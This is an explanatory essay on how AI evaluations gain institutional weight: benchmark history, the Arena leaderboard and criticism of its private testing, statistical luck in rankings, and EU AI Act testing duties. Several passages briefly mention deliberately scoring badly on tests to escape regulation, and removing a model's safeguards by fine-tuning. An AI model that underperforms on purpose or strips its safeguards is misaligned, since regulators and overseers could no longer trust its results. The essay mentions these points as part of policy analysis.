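# The institutional role of AI evaluation in regulation and competition

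## What an AI evaluation is and how its result comes to matter

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves and how much risk it carries. The model is the trained program, and the system is that program plus the software through which people use it. Computer scientists began testing models to find out whether their methods worked, and for decades few people outside the field cared about the scores. Now companies consult the scores when they choose a model, European law imposes duties based on what a model can do, and the US and Chinese governments want to examine some models before their public release. The developer is the company that builds a model and puts it on the market. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, which may be the developer, a government institute or an outside organisation.

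### One model, several procedures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, said in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that people in AI use some key terms inconsistently. NIST was still asking the public for help with the definitions in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). To see the differences between the terms, suppose a company has built a language model, Tern, and hopes to sell it to employment agencies for sorting job applications.

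To evaluate Tern, the company's engineers give it several hundred old applications and compare its shortlists with those of experienced recruiters. They also swap the names on the CVs to see whether the ranking changes, and try to get Tern to reveal an applicant's home address. In NIST's scheme, testing is one of several methods of evaluation and follows a strictly specified procedure that someone else could repeat. Interviewing the recruiters who tried Tern would therefore count as evaluation but not as testing. Most people who work with language models use the two words interchangeably.

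Next the engineers run Tern on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Tern answers 840 of the 1,000 questions correctly. Its score of 84% means very little until other models have answered the same questions and somebody has put the scores in a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. Tern ranks fourth. If the organisers keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, the benchmark is a held-out test.

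An agency considering Tern may not want to take the seller's numbers on trust. An audit is an outside examination of the developer's practices and claims. The auditor reads the test logs, asks who picked the old applications, and perhaps reruns some of the tests. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, adds that an auditor works against requirements set beforehand. Unlike a benchmark, which produces a number, an audit produces a judgement on whether, and how far, the company met the requirements.

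If the findings are good, an independent body may issue a certificate stating that Tern meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for statements by a third party, which neither supplies the product nor has an interest in using it. The same statement from Tern's developer is called a declaration. A test by the employment agency, as a prospective user, would be a second-party activity. An outside firm that tests on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control still counts as the first party.

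Conformity assessment is the hardest of these terms because it has a wide and a narrow sense. For ISO/IEC it covers any demonstration that a product, process or person meets specified requirements, including testing and certification. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses it more narrowly. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines it as the process of showing that a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that sorts job applications, fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes an internal route, in which the company checks its own system, and a third-party route through a notified body, an organisation that an EU state authorises for the purpose. A company may collect certificates because its customers like them, but under the Act's high-risk rules it may not sell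 Tern for this use without a conformity assessment, except in exceptional cases.

### How shared tests became the norm

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the word "benchmark" first referred to running one program on several computers to decide which to buy. By 1976 the practice was common enough to have standard libraries of mock programs. *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts that public bodies had more reason to benchmark rigorously because they had to compare vendors fairly, while private firms could settle for cheaper, less rigorous methods.

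AI researchers took up the idea for a different reason: their funders had stopped believing them. The fullest account is *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM engineer. In 1966, a committee under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything from the failures. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Most American companies and academics limited themselves to very narrow problems or left the field.

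Jelinek's group at IBM, which started on speech recognition in 1972, got around the complaint by comparing rival algorithms on the same training and test material and letting a fixed, automatic measure decide between them. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research funding agency, extended the comparison to whole research groups, giving every site the same data and scoring rule. Liberman thinks that DARPA mainly wanted to reassure sceptics, and reports that many researchers felt they were back in kindergarten. They later accepted the approach. Newcomers could join because the task was well defined and the data were supplied, and steady small gains gave DARPA something to show for its money during decades without a great product. Frequent scoring also changed the daily work, since a researcher could make a change, see whether the score rose,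 and try another.

Parts of the idea were older. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points to Bill Highleyman, who set out many of the principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition and sent the dataset to other researchers by post. DARPA added the authority to make everyone use it. The agency extended the approach from speech to text retrieval, summarisation and translation, and the rest of machine learning later adopted it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) partly credits this spread to David Aha, a graduate student who created a repository at UCI from which anyone could download standard datasets.

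ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images, made the method famous. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. Every group trained on the same pictures, and the organisers scored every model on the same held-out set. A model got five guesses per picture and failed if none was right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner failed on 28.2% of the pictures in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The 2017 winner failed on 2.25%, and the organisers ended the classification contest. By then, a new method was expected to beat the best existing score on a recognised benchmark, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for this expectation.

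Language models have strained this arrangement. Their benchmarks often combine many tasks, so somebody has to decide how to add up the scores. A more serious problem is that developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which may include the test questions, whereas ImageNet contestants trained their models on pictures the organisers supplied. Wayne's method depended on keeping training and test data separate, and that separation is no longer automatic.

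### Four things a result can do

At minimum, a researcher who sees Tern's 84% learns something about the method behind the model, and nothing further need happen. Buyers can also use the score to compare products. An agency without time to try nine models can use the leaderboard to choose three to try. In its notice on the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST names procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports should inform, but concedes that consistent practice is "only beginning to emerge".

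An evaluation result can trigger a legal duty. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's text ties that risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evidence that a model is very capable can therefore change its developer's obligations. A result can also determine whether a product may be sold, as when a notified body reviews a system's test records and refuses to approve it.

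With each step up, the effect of a result depends more on people other than the tester. An engineer can learn from a score that nobody else sees. A ranking has no effect until buyers believe it, and a duty or a ban needs an authority that accepts the result as grounds for acting. Only the duty and the ban require legal or political power. The operator of a popular leaderboard can ruin a product's sales without any authority, and a government can use political power without a statute by pressing a company to wait. The test may be the same in every case. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, observes that even with mature evaluations, some jurisdictions might require them and others leave them voluntary.

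### The buyer's problem

A buyer may rely on a stranger's test when trying the product would not reveal its quality. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which customers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. Their typical example was repair work, where the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new gearbox.

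Tern is much like the gearbox, because the agency sees how the people Tern shortlisted turned out but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. *AI Certification* (2021) explains what a third party can add. Some qualities show up only as trends over many observations. A single customer cannot gather that many, but an organised tester can, so more tests help. Other qualities, such as what the company did with applicants' data, cannot be seen from outside however long one watches. Checking them requires an audit by someone with inside information.

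*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which buyers cannot tell good AI products from "lemons". A good product always has high accuracy and copes with unfamiliar data. A lemon either has low accuracy or has high accuracy but copes badly with unfamiliar data. In an invented example, 50 of 100 products are good and worth 100 each to the buyer, the other 50 are lemons that do 60 worth of damage each, and every product costs 30. A buyer who picks blindly gains 20 on average before paying, and so loses 10 overall. Sensible buyers therefore avoid all the products, including the good ones. If an honest label then shows accuracy and 25 of the lemons score low, buyers avoid those 25. The remaining 75 bring an average gain of about 47, or 17 after the price, so buyers return to the market, although a third of the products labelled as highly accurate are still lemons.

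### Validity and gaming

That leftover third is a problem of validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists have argued over it for a long time, chiefly about intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka carry their reasoning over to benchmarks. A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions. The most modest conclusion is that a model would do about as well on fresh questions of the same kind. For a model $f$ and a test of $n$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the score is an average error,

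$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for each answer. This is a fair estimate of the error on new questions if the model has not learned from the test, if the questions are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Even then the estimate is loose. On 1,000 questions, Tern's 84% has a margin of roughly two points either way, so a rival at 85% may be no better.

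"Tern is good at choosing staff" is a much bigger conclusion, and more questions of the same kind will not establish it. Drawing it requires assuming that the recruiters' old choices were good and that next year's applicants will resemble the old ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. A score good enough to guide an engineer may therefore be a poor reason to ban a product, and each new use needs its own argument. Low scores also need careful interpretation. When every model did badly at predicting young people's life outcomes in one sociological contest, researchers wondered whether such outcomes were unpredictable, but too few cases or missing information could also have explained the failure.

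Benchmark builders do not always make these arguments. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is supposed to measure can mislead research and policy, and offers a checklist for writing new tests.

Gaming is a separate problem, in which someone raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. If Tern's developer trained it on the 1,000 questions, it might score 97% and sort applications exactly as before. Scores can also be inflated by accident, when the questions appear in training data that nobody checked. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions are kept secret. NIST (2026) launched a programme of such tests in July, with the agency as neutral host and a public leaderboard, though it opened with only three tests and results from a single model.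 A developer who can submit repeatedly may still learn from the scores alone, which does not always spoil the estimate but can make it much less precise. Keeping the questions secret also does not make a test valid if it measures the wrong thing.

### Three questions

The same score of 84% can thus be a curiosity, a selling point or grounds for a ban, depending on the answers to three questions.

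- Who tests? The developer knows the model best and has the most to gain from a good result; an outsider may be freer to report a bad one but sees less.
- Who relies on the result? It may be nobody but the engineers, or it may be buyers, investors or a regulator who could not easily repeat the test.
- Who can act on it? A buyer can walk away and a developer can delay its own release, but it takes legal or political power to impose a duty on an unwilling company or to keep its model off the market.

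## Arena: a public leaderboard and the choice of models

Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a leaderboard, which a buyer can consult without running any tests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Nobody has to act on its rankings, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote them when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

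*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the advantages its founders hoped to gain over a fixed benchmark. Users bring their own questions, so the questions stay fresh and resemble what people really ask. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters cannot simply favour a brand. Developers cannot train on questions that have not yet been asked, but they can train on past ones, which became one of the leaderboard's problems.

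### From votes to a rating

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking contestants who meet in pairs. Every model $i$ gets a rating $R_i$, and the chance that a voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$ depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

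A computer then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If voters prefer model A to model B in 64 votes out of 100, the formula rates A about 100 points above B. If B beats C by the same margin, C is rated about 100 points below B, and the formula predicts that A would win 76 votes in 100 against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena has published the code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the part of the data it releases.

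The method assumes that preferences line up in this way, that the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests, and that a chain of contests links every model to every other. The sampling assumption has caused the most argument. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of the votes and tested them on votes they had held back. Bradley–Terry ratings, which Arena adopted in December 2023, were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in competitive video gaming, handled uneven numbers better. Arena does show some models more often than others, but the company responds in its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it reweights the votes to keep the ratings unbiased however often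 a model appears.

Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. At that number, a model's share of wins against evenly matched opponents has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured value and the true one) of about 1.6 percentage points. One rating point changes the expected share of wins by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst places that the uncertainty allows.

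### A university project with paying customers

The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025. A month later it raised 100 million dollars in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reports a valuation of 600 million dollars, citing unnamed sources. In September 2025 LMArena (2025) announced its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how a model does with Arena's users. LMArena (2026) put its annualised revenue at more than 30 million dollars in December 2025, and the figure had reached 100 million by June 2026. The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has conceded that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur as subscription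 income would.

Arena's latest funding round, in October 2026, valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. Arena released an Alignment Index at the same time, meant to measure how far models depart from human values in real use.

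Arena ranks models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and names all three among the developers that use its evaluations to improve their models. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the firms that hire people to grade answers for developers. A developer might therefore pay for the feedback and regard the public rank as a bonus. Still, Arena now has a commercial reason, which it did not have as a student project, to please the largest developers it ranks.

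### The best of many tries

The most detailed criticism of Arena came before it sold anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers, held from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests.

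Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. A developer could enter several versions at once, see every score, and release the version it liked. The other scores stayed private. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta, entered shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard raises Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from a university.

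Trying many versions raises the best score even if the versions are all the same. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions with a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The measurements scatter around 1,200 in a bell curve, so any one version has a 93.3% chance of landing below 1,215. The chance that all ten land below 1,215 is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 50%. Half the time, then, the best of the ten measures 1,215 or more. The average tells the same story, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard errors above the middle:

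$$1200 + 1.54 \times 10 \approx 1215$$

The developer has gained about 15 points without improving anything. The gain would be about 6 points with two versions and about 20 with 27.

A 15-point lead means winning 52 votes in 100. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

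Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the identical copies differed by no more than chance would produce. That is right, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to choose between two scores that differ only by chance will publish the higher one.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which cannot both come from the same assumptions. Arena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The ten-version arithmetic gives a figure much closer to Arena's. Gains of 100 points would require very noisy scores or versions that truly differ. If the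 versions truly differ, private testing has helped the developer find one that voters like better, which Arena also pointed out and called a good thing.

The value of Arena's rankings to buyers depends on whether they receive the model that was ranked. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry turned out to differ from the version people could download, so anyone who had picked Llama 4 for its rank would have installed a different model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its rules.

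### Who gets the votes

Each contest produces a question and a judgement on two answers, which developers can use as training data. A developer that hosts its own model sees every question sent to it, while one whose model is hosted by another company may be limited to public data, or to requesting 20% of the contests involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

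Arena disputed the claim that open models got only 8.8% of the data and gave their share as 40.9%. The figures differ because Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only models whose developers also release more than the weights. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Most of the data still went to a few closed developers, and Arena agrees that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

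To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained the same model on different mixtures. Without any Arena data, it won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of Arena's. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%. It improved little on other kinds of task, so the training seems to have taught the model what Arena's users like more than it made the model generally better. Arena responded that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena. That correlation supports using ArenaHard as a substitute for Arena for models in general, but it is weaker evidence for a model trained to do well on Arena.

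### What Arena changed

Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. Willison thought Arena's first response skipped the most interesting point, that developers could submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

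In its longer reply, Arena promised to state openly that developers may test several versions, to mark the models it retires, and to label some scores "provisional" until new votes arrived. The label was to apply only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, but the 2026 policy extends it to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | What Arena does under its April 2026 policy |
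|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Gives private scores to the developer only and then removes the model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Allows several versions, within what its system can handle |
| Retire the same share of closed and open models | Keeps the right to retire models, for example when cheaper and better ones exist |
| Show models most often where their rating is least certain | Shows models mostly at equal rates, with more contests for new and leading ones |
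| List every retired model | Keeps a public list |

The preliminary label corrects for luck in the best score if Arena counts enough new votes, but it does not reveal the hidden scores, which would show buyers how many tries a developer needed. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test private versions of their models and receive the conversations from those tests.

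### A winner by luck

A leaderboard can overstate how good its top model is even if nobody tests models in private. When closely matched models have slightly noisy scores, the top one probably ranks first partly by luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck raises the top model's score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they drew 5,000 random samples of about 270 tasks each. They ranked all 173 models on each sample and recorded how far the winner scored above its own average on the full 500 tasks. This excess is due to luck, which affects scores more in a smaller sample, so they scaled it down to estimate the effect on the full test.

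The two tied leaders had a published score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score, leaving 78.3%, and found that 13 models belong to a leading group whose order the test cannot determine. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of them had more than one model in the leading group. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by ranking models on half of each test's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. The theory behind the method assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one population, but software problems often come from the same few projects. The corrections on SWE-bench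 broadly held up when Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption.

This bias comes from the small number of tasks, so keeping the questions secret does not remove it. Adding tasks reduces it, but halving the exaggeration takes four times as many. Buyers could also ignore which model ranks first. Someone choosing among 13 models that the test cannot distinguish might as well take the cheapest.

### Secret questions

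Held-out tests address a different problem, in which developers build their models to suit the test questions, so a model may score well and still disappoint customers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial market to study how keeping the questions secret affects this gap between scores and customer satisfaction.

In the simulation, six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds for 51 groups of customers. Each model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting on its own. Benchmarks and customer groups each assign weights to these abilities, but benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Developers cannot see a benchmark's exact weights, so they guess them from their scores and shift their spending towards whatever raises the score fastest. Customers choose a developer partly by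 its published score, but their satisfaction depends on what its model can do for them. The gap is the published score minus that satisfaction.

Making the questions and their weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the secret version rewarded. A secret test still influences what developers build, and secrecy will not correct a test that rewards something customers do not need. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction of real markets. They chose the six abilities and set the customers' weights by hand, and the gap partly follows from those choices. The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens.

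### Do rankings move buyers?

Xu and colleagues assume that organisations use rankings to choose models, and Dave and colleagues build the same assumption into their simulated customers. Neither team measures real purchases. Developers' behaviour is better evidence, though indirect. They quote their ranks at launch, Meta prepared 27 versions, and some pay Arena for analysis. This shows that sellers think rankings matter, or at least that they want the feedback. Investors have also put large sums into Arena because they expect demand for evaluation, but that isn't evidence that a high rank brings money to the model's developer.

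For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of them doctoral students, about how they pick models. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' advice, and one estimated its share at 90%. One researcher chose ChatGPT because it was the first model that colleagues in the lab had adopted. The interviewees distrusted rankings but used them as a rough guide, and they preferred Arena's human votes to fixed tests. Mostly those who study language processing felt pressure to compare against the top-ranked model. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs.

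Sadeghi and colleagues call this combination of distrust and use nearly universal, although they also found that five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Rankings could have reached the interviewees indirectly, if colleagues who advised them had read one. The researchers recruited through one university department and personal contacts, and they do not claim that the results generalise. Their interviewees, who were researchers themselves, are also not typical buyers. A company spending millions on a model might study the rankings more closely, or might run its own tests and ignore them.

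So there is only weak direct evidence that rankings change what people buy or use, and little more than assertion that they affect investment in the ranked developers. Better evidence would be hard to get because good models tend to rank high and would sell well even if nobody ranked them. The winner's curse suggests one way around this problem. If a test cannot distinguish between two models and luck puts one first, any extra customers that model gains would come from its rank rather than its quality.

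### Public buyers

A government agency has to justify the model it buys, and a popular vote is a poor justification. Arena's users are also unlikely to ask the questions a tax office would. US agencies can use guidance published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its draft NIST AI 800-2 covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions.

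For a purchase, how a model would do on the wider pool of similar questions matters more than its score on the test itself. Suppose two companies bid for a contract and their models score 79% and 78% on 500 questions. The first model did better on those questions, but as an estimate of performance on similar ones, each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. An official who understood this would treat the bids as equal on quality and compare their prices.

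The guidance is voluntary, and neither document obliges an agency to require a test or to reject a bidder that does badly. An agency can make a score binding by writing it into a contract, and the choice of benchmark then affects how public money is spent. A company that loses the contract has good reason to ask whether the benchmark's questions resembled the work.

NIST's programme of tests on sequestered data, which opened in July 2026, would stop bidders from training on the questions. But keeping the questions secret does not remove the luck in the winner's score, and the questions may not match the agency's work. The programme also had results from only one model at its launch, so agencies could not use it to compare models.

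## The EU AI Act: evaluation as a legal duty

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, obliges some companies that sell AI in the European Union to evaluate their products and show the evidence to the authorities on request. Leaderboards and NIST's advice on benchmarks, by contrast, are not binding on buyers or US agencies. The Act has separate testing rules for high-risk systems, which it classifies by their intended use, and for systemic-risk models, which it identifies mostly by the computing power used to train them.

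Both could apply to Tern, the invented model that sorts job applications. If its developer had trained it with enough computing power, the rules for systemic-risk models would apply whether or not anyone used Tern to choose staff.

### When a company may check itself

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. AI systems for these uses are high-risk, except some that do only narrow clerical work. Tern does not qualify for that exception because it profiles people. An AI system is also high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to check.

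The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds that the developer has defined in advance. The Act sets no pass mark, so Tern's developer might decide that Tern must agree with experienced recruiters on 80% of applications, and that changing the name on a CV may alter the ranking in at most 1% of cases. It would have to justify both numbers in its technical documentation.

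The developer then needs a conformity assessment, and the type of system determines who carries it out.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as sorting job applications | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
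| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A company that assesses itself checks its quality management, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration that the system complies. No outsider needs to see the test results before the sale. National authorities can ask for them later and take the system off the market if it does not comply.

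A notified body reads the same documentation and can inspect the training and test data. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own, and it can refuse a certificate. The EU borrowed this arrangement from its product safety law, where the record of notified bodies with medical devices is disputed. Notified bodies do not assess most uses in Annex III.

### Late standards, later dates

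Harmonised standards are meant to replace the developer's own choices with agreed methods. The European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A standard for accuracy could specify which error rates Tern's developer should measure and how many applications to test.

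The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, still opposed delaying the Act and pressed for the standards to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. The proposal, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and assessment bodies, with December 2027 as the latest date.

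The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that followed, sets the dates in the table above. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them alongside a new ban, from December 2026, on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The package delays the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months from August 2026, and those for regulated products by 12 months from August 2027.

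Without a standard, Tern's developer can still assess itself, but has to guess what accuracy the authorities will accept as "appropriate". A developer of facial recognition software can assess itself only if there is a standard. If the standards were late again, every such developer would need a notified body, and there may not be enough notified bodies.

### Computing power as the trigger

Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it ranks among the most capable. Article 51 mentions benchmarks as a way to judge this, but it also presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers do with decimal numbers. In practice this count, rather than a test score, usually triggers the duty to evaluate.

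Developers can estimate the count with a common rule of thumb. If a model has $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its developer trains it on $D$ tokens (pieces of words), then training takes about

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

operations. For each token and parameter, the computer spends about two operations on predicting the next token and four on working out how to correct the prediction. Suppose Tern has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That makes $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the extra text had barely improved Tern.

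Developers can do this calculation before training starts. The European Commission expects them to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and at that point there may be no finished model to test.

Test results matter mainly in exceptions to the threshold. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model, unusually, lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, can prompt a designation by raising an alert.

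### Is the threshold still right?

A count of training operations is available earlier than a test score and is harder to fake, because large training runs leave bills and records. A developer trying to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on a test much more easily than it could hide the amount of computation it used.

The weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives

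$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about a third of the threshold. V3 nonetheless matched some of the leading models of its time on several benchmarks. As training methods improve, more capable models will stay below a fixed line. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, since it lets developers of fairly ordinary models cross it. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, which can make a large difference to how well it does.

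The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, so that the rules keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission would do so through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has promised more guidance on the thresholds through such acts and technical standards.

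Raising the compute threshold would free ordinary models from the extra duties, but it would not cover efficient ones like V3. Adding a benchmark might cover them, but it would also give developers a reason to score badly, the opposite of their incentive on Arena. The Commission would then need tests that work even when developers aren't trying to show their models at their best.

### What developers of systemic-risk models must do

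Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

When the Act entered into force, there were hardly any standardised protocols for evaluating general-purpose AI models. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that no standards existed for the quality of these evaluations, and named four properties that standards should secure. A result should be true of the test situation, carry over to the world outside and be reproducible by other people, and other organisations should be able to run the test on their own equipment. As an example of a result that did not carry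 over, they cited Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model went along with harmful requests. The result was a poor guide to the real risk because anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Paskov and colleagues wanted a standing group of independent researchers to write the standards and keep them up to date.

The EU relied on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must find another adequate way. Meta declined to sign, but the Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed.

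The Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. The developer must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

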